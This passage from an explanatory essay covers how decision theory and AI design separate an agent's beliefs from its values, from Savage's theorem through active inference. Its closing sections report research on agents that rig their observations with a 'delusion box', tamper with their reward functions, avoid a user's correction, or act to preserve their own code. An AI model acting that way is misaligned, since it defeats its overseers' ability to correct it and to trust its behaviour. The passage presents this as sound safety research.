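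Luo and colleagues limit the model to one agent with one goal. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and the agent knows where it starts, so it never has to choose a plan while a relevant fact is in doubt.

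## Whether choices reveal belief and value separately

In the models so far, a designer specifies the agent's beliefs and values separately, but an outside observer sees only what the agent does. A robot that always uses the crosswalk may think a collision is likely elsewhere, or may think it is unlikely but care enormously about avoiding it. Richens and Everitt's observer could work out the probability an agent assigned to rain from the point where it stopped carrying an umbrella, but the observer already knew the agent's utilities. An observer who doesn't know them has to infer beliefs and values at the same time.

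### What Savage's theorem delivers

Savage thought choices could reveal belief and value separately. His theorem starts only from an agent's ranking of acts. If the ranking satisfies his seven postulates, there is exactly one probability function over states that, combined with a utility function over consequences, gives expected utilities that match the ranking. The utility function is also unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

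Savage infers probabilities from bets. Suppose the cook can win the same prize by betting that the egg is rotten or that he will draw a red ball from an urn of 100. If he prefers to bet on the urn, Savage infers that he thinks a red ball is more likely than a rotten egg. If he is indifferent when 20 balls are red, and is equally willing to bet on any single ball, his probability for "rotten" is 0.2. Gaifman and Liu (2017) point out in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that the omelet example's two states are too few for this method. Savage therefore needs infinitely many states, which an endless series of draws could supply.

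Two of the postulates make bets a consistent guide to belief. One requires an agent that prefers one consequence to another to keep that preference given any event that matters to its choices. The other requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on.

The theorem also needs the assumption, which no postulate states, that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that the postulates guarantee only that *some* utility function of this kind fits the agent's choices, not that it is the agent's own.

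### Two cooks who always agree

The omelet example shows how much this matters. The first cook below is the original one. The second thinks the egg is equally likely to be good or rotten, and his utilities are 1.6 times the first cook's when the egg is good and 0.4 times when it is rotten.

| Act | First cook: good (0.8) | First cook: rotten (0.2) | Second cook: good (0.5) | Second cook: rotten (0.5) | Expected utility for both |
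|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 6 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Break into saucer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Throw away | 4.8 | 5 | 7.68 | 2 | 4.84 |

The two cooks would also agree about any other act with these two states. Expected utility is a sum of products of the form P(s) × U(c, s), so multiplying the utilities in a state by some number and dividing its probability by the same number leaves the sum unchanged. The new probabilities only have to add up to 1, as 0.8 ÷ 1.6 and 0.2 ÷ 0.4 do.

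Watching the cooks learn does not separate their beliefs from their values either. Suppose both notice a smell that is twice as likely to come from a rotten egg as from a good one. The first cook's probability for "rotten" rises to one third and the second's to two thirds. Every act's expected utility for the second cook is now 0.8 times what it is for the first, so they still make the same choice.

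Some theorists reply that this is harmless, because both descriptions predict the cook's behavior equally well. But people often want to know an agent's beliefs for reasons other than predicting its behavior. A neighbor about to use eggs from the same carton would want to know whether the cook thinks one in five is rotten or one in two. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of an investor who consults a real estate expert about future prices and does not care whether the expert will buy a house.

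### Aumann's objection

The second cook is peculiar, since it is hard to see why the same omelet should be worth four times as much when the sixth egg is good. The mathematician Robert Aumann described a more natural case in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971 and published in 1987. In Baccelli's version, Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon, so she would like to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets.

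If she lives, x dollars will have utility x for him. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change this:

| If she dies, he would be | Utility of x dollars then | His probability that she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| more cautious | √x | 1/2 | it depends on the prize |
| ascetic | −x | 1/3 | her death is less likely than something impossible |
| devastated | the same for any x | 1/2 | 0 |
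| downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cautious husband is inconsistent by Savage's standards because his choice of bet depends on the size of the prize. Suppose he can bet on his wife's death, which he thinks has a probability of 0.5, or on an event with a probability of 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the bet on the unlikely event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the unlikely event. For a prize of $9, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on her death. The ascetic husband would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, because he would not want the money if she died.

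The preferences of both these husbands violate Savage's postulates, so the decision theorist can at least tell that something is wrong. The other two husbands satisfy every postulate. The theorist would report that the devastated husband is certain his wife will live, and his wife might agree to the operation because of that report.

According to Tsakas, Savage conceded that the difficulty was serious but accepted it for want of a better theory. He also suggested redescribing the consequences. One consequence is that Mr. Smith wins $50 and has lost his wife, and another is that he wins $50 and still has her. Each consequence can have its own utility, which no longer needs to vary with the state.

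Savage's method requires *constant acts*, which produce the same consequence in every state. One such act would give Mr. Smith "$50 and she has survived" even in the state where she dies. The omelet example has a milder form of this problem. The cook must rank, alongside his real options, an act that produces a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one, as Gaifman and Liu observe. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts of different value are enough, as long as each act has finitely many possible consequences. This removes most of the impossible acts, but the utilities in their system still do not depend on the state.

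### Evidence beyond ordinary bets

One approach is to measure the utilities first, using probabilities that the agent only supposes. Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, rely on people's ability to adjust their preferences when they get new information about how likely the states are. Suppose the downhearted husband imagines that his wife has a 90% chance of living, and would then be indifferent between $5 if she lives and $90 if she dies. If a dollar were worth the same to him either way, $45 would have been enough, so a dollar must be worth half as much to him if she dies. In his actual situation, he is indifferent between $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. Since each dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies, he must think the two outcomes equally likely.

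Baccelli examines a fuller version of the method, in which Mr. Smith also compares prospects that differ in his wife's chances, such as "$100 and she has died" with "$0 and she has survived". Nobody could offer him that choice, so the decision theorist must rely on his stated preferences. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in some such way when the agent cannot influence the events. Even with this method, the decision theorist cannot find the devastated husband's probability, but can show that he ignores bets on her death because he would not care about the money, rather than because he thinks her death impossible.

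Tsakas tries to separate belief from value using only bets, by adding a second uncertain fact. In his example, a man is paralyzed and his wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered. Doctors enter him in a drug trial and tell her he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care whether he got the drug or the placebo.

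Suppose, to add some numbers, that she thinks the drug would raise his chance to 30%. Her overall probability of recovery is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. If he recovers, the probability that he had the placebo is 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25, and if he does not, it is 0.45 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5625. An observer can find both figures from bets about the treatment that pay out only if he recovers, or only if he does not. Within each set of bets, money always has the same value to her. The observer then looks for the overall probability of recovery, r, that agrees with the announced 50%:

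0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5.

The solution is r = 0.2, and her probability that he would recover on the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, the belief the observer wanted.

If there is no trial, a doctor's prediction can serve the same purpose, provided the wife believes there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan. Tsakas (2026) published the final version as *Belief Identification by Proxy*. The method works only if she considers the extra fact relevant to his recovery, since otherwise both conditional probabilities would be 0.5 and any r would solve the equation. She must also believe the announced 50%. The bets do not test this assumption, and it is what excludes the other combinations of probability and utility. Still, it is much easier to accept than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

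### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Savage's framework separates acts from states. An Alignment Forum post, *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, objects that the agent therefore has no probabilities for its own acts and must also rank acts it considers impossible, such as making a coin flip determine whether there is a nuclear attack.

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the main theorem, removes the compartments. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent assigns each of them both a probability P and a *desirability* D. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could be true. If X and Y cannot both be true,

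D(X or Y) = [P(X)D(X) + P(Y)D(Y)] ÷ [P(X) + P(Y)].

"I get a six-egg omelet and the egg was good" is one proposition with its own desirability, so value can depend on the state, and the cook does not have to imagine any miracles. But preferences now determine even less about the agent's beliefs than Savage claimed. Let a proposition that is certain to be true have desirability 0. Then if P and D fit the agent's preferences, so do

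P′(X) = P(X) × [1 + cD(X)] and D′(X) = D(X) ÷ [1 + cD(X)]

for any number c that keeps 1 + cD(X) positive for every proposition. (One can also change the zero and unit of D′, as with any utility scale.)

This works because P′ equals P + cPD and the product P′D′ equals PD. Both P and PD add up when one combines incompatible propositions, so P′ and P′D′ do too, and the averaging rule still holds. D′ also rises whenever D rises, so every preference stays the same.

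For example, suppose the cook gives "the egg is good" probability 0.8 and desirability 1, and gives "the egg is rotten" desirability −4. If c is −0.375, the factor 1 + cD is 0.625 for "good" and 2.5 for "rotten". Multiplying the probabilities by these factors makes both 0.5, and dividing the desirabilities by them gives 1.6 and −1.6. This is the same change of belief that separated the two cooks.

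Here, however, the factor depends only on how desirable a proposition is. Two equally desirable propositions keep the same relative probability, so preferences do reveal which of them the agent thinks more likely. If desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0 and the probabilities would be unique, but that is a strong assumption. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce instead adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely than others, so the missing information comes from something other than preference, as it did with Mr. Smith.

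### Could desire be a kind of belief?

A model that gives every proposition both a probability and a desirability may not need both. One view in moral philosophy is that to desire something is just to believe that it is good. An agent's values would then be among its beliefs about the world, and evidence could correct them. David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988), and in a 1996 sequel, that this view conflicts with standard decision theory.

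Let A be "the council closes the street to cars" and let A° be "it would be good if the council closed the street to cars". Let desirability run from 0 to 1. A short version of the argument goes as follows:

1. A rational agent desires A exactly as much as it believes A°, so D(A) = P(A°).
2. This remains true when the agent's beliefs change, and A° remains the same proposition.
3. When the agent learns that A is true, its new probability for A° is its old probability for A° given A, written P(A° | A).
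4. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Lewis calls this *invariance*.
5. So P(A°) = P(A° | A), which means that the agent never treats A as evidence for or against A°.
6. But an agent that satisfies this equation can learn something that makes it false.

For the last step, suppose the agent assigns a probability of one quarter to each of the four combinations of truth and falsity for A and A°. P(A°) and P(A° | A) are both one half, as the equation requires. The agent then learns that at least one of the two is true. The three remaining combinations then each have a probability of one third, so P(A°) rises to two thirds while P(A° | A) is still one half. By the first premise, the desirability of closing the street is now two thirds, but it would fall to one half if the agent learned that the council had closed it, which invariance forbids. Only agents that are already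 certain about too much avoid the contradiction.

Each of the main replies rejects a different part of the argument. Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit, in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), deny that A° must remain the same proposition. On some accounts of ethics, the meaning of "good" depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, much as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is. When the agent learns something, its state of mind changes, so the sentence "closing the street is good" may express a new proposition. The last two probabilities would then be probabilities of different propositions.

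In *Desire-as-Belief Revisited* (2009), Richard Bradley and Christian List show that desire as belief and invariance can be consistent if one carefully separates propositions about value from ordinary factual ones. The information that caused the trouble, "A or A°", is partly about value. But the fifth step still applies to plain facts such as A, so the agent can never take the council's closing of the street as evidence that closing it was good. That seems too strict if the council is usually wise.

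In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016), Bradley and Orri Stefánsson point out that invariance conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using. Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and what the agent already knows is no longer news. In the standard version, A's desirability becomes 0 once the agent learns A, however much the agent wanted it. Bradley and Orri Stefánsson also refute, without relying on invariance, every version of desire as belief that has only two levels of goodness, including the simplest. Versions with many levels can be consistent, provided the content of propositions about value is not fixed.

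So Lewis's argument rules out less than it first seemed to. But the surviving versions of the view that values are beliefs about goodness would not make a machine's design much simpler. A program that stored its values this way would still need special rules that either let the content of those beliefs shift or limit which facts count as evidence for them.

### When the agent may be irrational

All of these theories assume that the agent is rational, which makes the observer's task easier than it usually is. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose, a person who knows that an event has a 1% chance may decide as if it had a 5% chance. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that anyone who measures belief by choice must count the 5% as her degree of belief. Someone else could say that her degree of belief is 1% and that she has an odd way of making decisions.

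The difficulty matters for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries to infer what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the program's task easier by assuming it already knows a person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation. The program has to explain this policy with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's mistakes, including false beliefs.

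Any reward function at all can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Three explanations are especially easy to construct:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed actions regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for each action they would take and 0 for the rest, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
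- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three predict the cook's behavior perfectly, so observing him further could not refute any of them. The choice among them matters for a machine that tries to help. Whatever the machine does, its loss will be at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that the cook's behavior alone cannot rule out.

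Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem can't be solved by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward yields the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The three easy explanations consist of the policy plus a few short instructions, so their complexity is close to the minimum.

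Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Given a sensible explanation, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The new explanation predicts the same behavior and is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation must be more complex than the three easy ones. It would have to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so an explanation would contain information about whose judgement it followed. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character.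 Counting the program's running time as part of its complexity does not change the conclusion.

### What an observer can add

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behavior alone, such as which desires are likely and roughly what counts as rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and a program that infers preferences needs some too.

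The most common assumption in programs that infer preferences from choices is that people choose well apart from random errors. When someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, a program built on this assumption misclassifies the mistake as a preference. Some researchers therefore specify particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer the person's preferences and the strength of the bias together.

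Another approach starts with tasks in which the observer knows what the person wants. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine (2018) assume that people who choose poor actions may be choosing well given mistaken beliefs about what their actions do. Their program estimates those beliefs from tasks with known goals, then uses them to interpret behavior when the goal is unknown. In simulations and a study with 12 people, it inferred intentions more accurately than a method that assumed correct beliefs. Like the announced 50% in the drug trial, the known goals settle one part of the explanation so that behavior can reveal the other.

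In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra and colleagues had a program learn a person's whole planner, given either some known rewards or an initial assumption that the person was nearly rational. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the program had to use an approximate, trainable planner, and the errors from that approximation outweighed the benefit.

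An observer could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. Instead of *folding*, which would give up the hand, she *calls*, matching his bet so that the better hand wins. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably cannot beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds those two cards. The two explanations give her opposite beliefs and desires but lead to the same action.

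If Alice were a program, her code might show which beliefs and values produced her choice. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it was below one half. This works only if a variable labeled as her chance of winning represents that chance. In a human brain, or any other system without labels, the observer would first have to find the part that represents it.

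## Designs that mix values with perception

An observer could read Alice's beliefs and values from her code only if her designer had stored them separately, and some designs don't separate them. One approach writes an agent's preferences as predictions, so the same kind of number represents both wanting something and expecting it. Another leaves the predictions alone but attaches the agent's values to something inside the agent, such as its incoming signals or its own model of the world. Both approaches solve real problems, but both can fail in ways that resemble wishful thinking.

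### Planning by assuming success

Computer scientists have powerful methods for calculating probabilities and would like to use them for planning as well. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how *control as inference* does this. The designer adds a yes-or-no variable for each step, meaning roughly that the step was a success, and sets the probability of "yes" to e^r, where r is the step's reward. The program then assumes that every step was a success and uses Bayes' rule to work out what the agent probably did. Under this assumption, the probability of a sequence of events is proportional to

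(probability that it happens) × e^(total reward).

This works well when the effects of actions are certain. The feasible sequence with the highest total reward is then the most probable, and every other feasible sequence is about 2.7 times less probable for each unit less reward it has.

The trouble starts with chance. Suppose an agent can refuse a bet, for a reward of 0, or accept it, with an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 3. The expected reward of accepting is −0.5, so the agent should refuse. But control as inference, in its simplest form, scores an action by the logarithm of the average of e^r over its outcomes. For the bet, this is

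ln(½e² + ½e⁻³) ≈ 1.31,

while refusing scores ln(e⁰) = 0. Accepting therefore looks better. (Since e² is greater than 1, it cannot really be a probability. Levine points out that subtracting the highest reward from all the others fixes this without changing the result. "Success" then has a probability of about 0.50 if the agent accepts and 0.14 if it refuses.)

Assuming success also changes the agent's forecast. Given that it accepted and succeeded, the probability that it won is ½e² ÷ (½e² + ½e⁻³), or about 0.993. This probability is correct for judging past successes, since a gambler who comes home rich has almost certainly won. But an agent that plans with this number expects to win because it wants to, much as Thomason's hiker could expect to stay dry.

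Levine traces the error to the chance event. Assuming success is meant to guide the program's choice of actions, but it also shifts the probabilities of things the program cannot choose, as if the program had some control over them.

The scale of the rewards also affects the agent's choice, although the unit of a utility scale is supposed to be arbitrary. If the designer divides all the rewards by ten, the bet scores about −0.02 and the agent refuses it. If the designer instead multiplies the original rewards by ten, the bet scores 19.3, almost as much as a certain gain of 20. As the rewards get larger, the agent comes closer to considering only the best outcome.

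Levine repairs this by holding the transition model fixed. The program must use the real probabilities of each action's outcomes, and assuming success may change only the probabilities of the actions. The bet's score is then its expected reward, −0.5. The repaired agent accepts the bet 38% of the time, down from 79%. It still accepts sometimes because the method also rewards some randomness in the agent's choices. With rewards ten times as large, it accepts less than 1% of the time.

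The repaired method is a standard way to approximate a probability distribution, but Levine admits that holding the transition model fixed departs somewhat from the convenient framework he started with. That framework treats both actions and coin tosses as unknowns to infer, so someone has to add the rule that wishes may affect actions but not coin tosses.

A program can make a related mistake even if it has no rewards. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A program learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box. The program then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. In its data, the chosen box always held the prize, so once it picks either box, it becomes certain that the prize is inside. The correct probability is one half, which is what Pearl's do(act) gives. Any program that learns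 to act by imitating people who know more than it does can make this mistake.

### Active inference

*Active inference* is a theory of the brain, developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that explains both perception and action in terms of prediction. On this theory, the brain predicts the signals it will receive from the senses. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. To pick up a mug, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand already holding the mug, and the arm moves until the prediction is correct. In Anscombe's supermarket example, this would be like using one list as both the shopper's list of what to buy and the detective's record of what the shopper buys.

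For planning, the agent gives each plan π a score called its *expected free energy*, and prefers plans with low scores. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) writes it as

G(π) = −E[KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))] − E[ln p̃(o)].

Here s is the hidden state of the world, o is an observation, q is the agent's beliefs, and E is an average over what the agent expects to happen. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is therefore the amount the agent expects to learn about the state. The second contains its preferences, expressed as a probability distribution p̃ that makes desirable observations likely. In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), for example, the desirable observations might be of places that contain food.

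Suppose the bet is now a machine that either always pays 2 or always costs 3, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. Let p̃(o) be proportional to e^r. The logarithm turns these probabilities back into rewards before the agent averages them, so the preference term correctly favors refusing by 0.5. But playing once would reveal which kind of machine it is, and the first term adds ln 2, or about 0.69, for that information. This outweighs the 0.5, so the agent plays.

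If the agent will have another turn, playing is sensible, because it can continue with a machine that pays and leave one that doesn't. On the last turn, playing is a mistake, because information is useful only if it can change a later choice, as in the tiger problem. Expected free energy still assigns information a value of its own, at a fixed exchange rate with reward. If the rewards were doubled, the agent would refuse to play, because playing would then cost it 1, which is more than the value assigned to the information.

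The bonus is there because, as *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out, the standard score evaluates fixed sequences of actions, which do not include reactions to later observations. It can evaluate "play twice", which has an expected reward of −1, but not "play, and play again only if it paid". Without a bonus for information, an agent that considered only fixed sequences would never try the machine. If its plans could include reactions, it could calculate the actual value of the information.

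*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) finds that the two methods differ mainly in where they put value. Control as inference adds success as a separate variable and otherwise keeps an accurate model of the world. Active inference builds the preferences into the model, which then predicts that the agent will get what it prefers. This leads active inference agents to seek information, whereas control as inference agents explore only by acting at random. In exchange, active inference gives up the strict separation between a model of what will happen and a statement of what the agent wants.

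### Can a prediction do the work of a desire?

Some defenders of the theory conclude that desires are predictions. Friston and two colleagues wrote in 2020 that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry. The view is appealing because one principle could explain a wide range of behavior, since even a bacterium or a tree behaves as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings.

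A familiar objection is that an agent that wants only to avoid surprises should sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. The usual reply is that the agent also predicts that its stomach will be full, and doesn't revise this prediction as it gets hungrier. The error therefore grows, and the agent can correct it only by leaving the room to eat.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that for a prediction to cause action, the brain must give it more weight than the evidence against it. Because the weights are relative, this means giving the evidence less weight. A single prediction cannot represent both that my hand is at my side and that I want it on the mug. If the brain ignored the evidence until the hand reached the mug, people could not watch a movement and correct it on the way, which they do constantly. A recent paper, *Active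 inference and speech motor control*, renews the objection.

Yon and colleagues add evidence from psychiatry. Some people with addictions feel strongly compelled to take a drug they expect not to enjoy, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe will have no effect. Both are hard to describe without separate states for what a person expects and what moves them to act.

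*How We Think* (Junker 2025) sets out a further objection from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" is what makes an agent drink. The prediction has to resist evidence, or else the agent would learn from a long thirsty walk that it doesn't drink when thirsty. But it also has to change when the agent learns that the water is contaminated. Writing every such exception into the prediction would take an endless list. An agent with separate desires can keep its beliefs about thirst and water and stop wanting this water.

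Junker argues that the debate has overlooked a difference between two versions of the theory. The version with stubborn predictions is an attempt to do without desires, but the version with expected free energy typically has one table for how states produce observations, another for how actions change states, and a third for preferred outcomes. An agent that prefers to see red but explores an entirely blue world learns to expect blue everywhere and still prefers red. The third table therefore does everything a desire is supposed to do, even though its entries are probabilities.

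*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) supports this reading. It compares an active-inference agent with an agent that has a quite different motive, and both form their beliefs about food by the same rule. The active-inference agent's preferences are in a separate target distribution, which gives running out of energy a low probability and treats all other states alike.

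The separation can still break down if both kinds of table learn in the same way. Junker discusses a 2021 proposal by Noor Sajid and colleagues in which an agent learns its preferences from how often it meets each outcome. He imagines such an agent in an Italian village, choosing at random from the only menu. If it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, it concludes that it likes spaghetti, orders more, and eats it for the rest of its life. In simulations by Sajid and colleagues, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to prefer the obstacles. The harm comes from letting evidence about what happens change a preference as if it were a belief, not from expressing the preference as a probability.

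Defenders of the reduction continue to develop it. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from the idea that the brain gives priority to certain predictions, which they call "first priors". Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, defines desire as a chain of inferences that runs from the agent's general emotional state to its confidence in particular plans. Either could be a good account of how brains produce desires, but a designer would still have to decide which numbers evidence may change, and that decision reintroduces most of the old distinction.

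*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* mixes the two more thoroughly, by letting an agent have preferences about its own beliefs. Changing one's mind becomes a trade-off between how attractive a belief is and how far it lies from what one believed before. Suppose a hiker's probability of rain is 0.8, she has no new evidence, and being sure of rain is one unit less pleasant for her than being sure of dry weather. If the cost of changing her mind is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, her best compromise is

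0.8e⁻¹ ÷ (0.8e⁻¹ + 0.2) ≈ 0.6.

This is the same calculation that made the gambler sure of winning. It may describe people well, but a robot that updated its beliefs this way would underestimate the chance of rain and pack too few raincoats.

### The delusion box

An agent can also have accurate beliefs and still fail to pursue what its designer cares about. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box*, any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. They consider four idealized agents with unlimited computing power, which differ mainly in what they value.

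| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | a reward signal that is part of its observations | sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | observations that show it has reached its goal | produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | predicting its next observation correctly | makes its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out possible environments | avoids using it constantly, since the box hides what it wants to learn |

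For the first agent, they calculate when the box becomes attractive. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be its average reward without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least p, because it gives the maximum reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would give it perfect rewards. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

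p > 1 ÷ (2 − r̄).

If its average reward is 0.8, this happens when p is about 0.83 at the latest, and the agent can raise p by exploring.

The reinforcement-learning agent can change its reward signal and leave its other observations intact, so it may know exactly what is going on in the world. Rules that keep desires out of beliefs would not help, because its beliefs are fine and it values the signal as its designer specified. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are worse off, since they have to replace their view of the world with an invented one.

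Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can change the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then acts exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its code, because it can give itself full reward as long as it survives.

### Values defined over a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes making utility depend on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he cannot see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares how they are, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would stop him from finding out. Watching a film shows him invented events, but it does not change his view of how the dogs are.

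A POMDP already assigns rewards to states rather than observations, but its designer lists the states in advance. Hibbard's agent has to learn the states by finding the most probable model of its environment, given everything it has done and observed. It then calculates utility from the states in that model, weighted by their probabilities.

In his worked example, the environment contains three yes-or-no variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them comes out wrong about once in a hundred steps. The agent can see two of the variables and gets a point when its guess matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a delusion box. After long training, it will very probably have learned the pattern.

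If P is the agent's probability that the hidden variable is "yes", then its best guess has an expected score of P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. By watching the other two variables, the agent can keep this score close to 1. If it blinded itself, errors in the pattern would build up unnoticed, and after a hundred steps it would guess correctly only about two times in three. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box.

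The proof covers only this example, and it depends on the agent needing information. In a completely predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model has no such need, so blocking its own observations neither helps nor harms it.

The utility function is hard to write because the designer must write it before the agent's model exists. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and having it search its model for something that fits. If nothing fits, the agent fails or has to keep learning. It may also find the wrong thing. Hibbard warns on his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that someone whose model classifies a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

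Some recent systems are similar. The agent in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) learns a compressed model of its environment and has preferences over the model's internal states, so it can plan without translating those states back into observations. But it plans by imagining many steps ahead without new observations, and the model can lose task-relevant information along the way, which is the gap in the paper's title. If the preferences depend on the lost information, the agent is choosing between futures that its model no longer distinguishes.

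### Judging the future by present values

Instead of changing its observations, an agent might change its values. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that can influence the program that calculates their rewards. An ordinary agent maximizes

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. Such an agent can do well by making its future reward function easier to satisfy. The proposed solution, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007, is to judge every future state by the reward function the agent has now, at time k:

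Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

Someone who values honesty today would then get no credit for a plan that begins with ceasing to value it.

The result depends on what the agent assumes about its later choices. Everitt and colleagues use a small simulated world in which the designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly gives more reward for rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also avoid the user or alter the function.

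| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Judges each state by the reward function in force at the time | makes both rocks and diamonds count, and collects both |
| Uses its present function, and foresees that a changed function would change its later actions | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function, and plans as if that function would always guide its actions | lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
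| Treats the intended function as an unknown fact, and the user's correction as evidence about it | goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

Judging by present values stops an agent from making its goals easier, but an agent that looks ahead will also protect those goals from correction, even if they are wrong. The agent in the third row accepts correction only because it is deliberately designed to plan on the false assumption that its values will stay the same. Its correctability therefore depends on a wrong forecast of its own behavior, which is an odd result for anyone who wants an agent's picture of reality to be accurate. Because of the same assumption, the agent will not protect its reward function from accidents.

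The agent in the fourth row needs no false assumption, but it has to know how the user's corrections relate to what the user intends. It cannot learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intended rewards, so the designer must supply it. If the designer gets the relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

All these results require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, for example, the agent might want to change it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate.

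Everitt and colleagues also combine this approach with Hibbard's by calculating rewards from the agent's beliefs, but the rewards then depend on how the agent's model encodes those beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model lists the states in the opposite order and represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behavior under the second, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresaw this might try to keep its old model and so refuse to learn. It could instead update the reward function whenever it updated the model, but it would need a way to translate between the old model and the new one.

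### When the model changes

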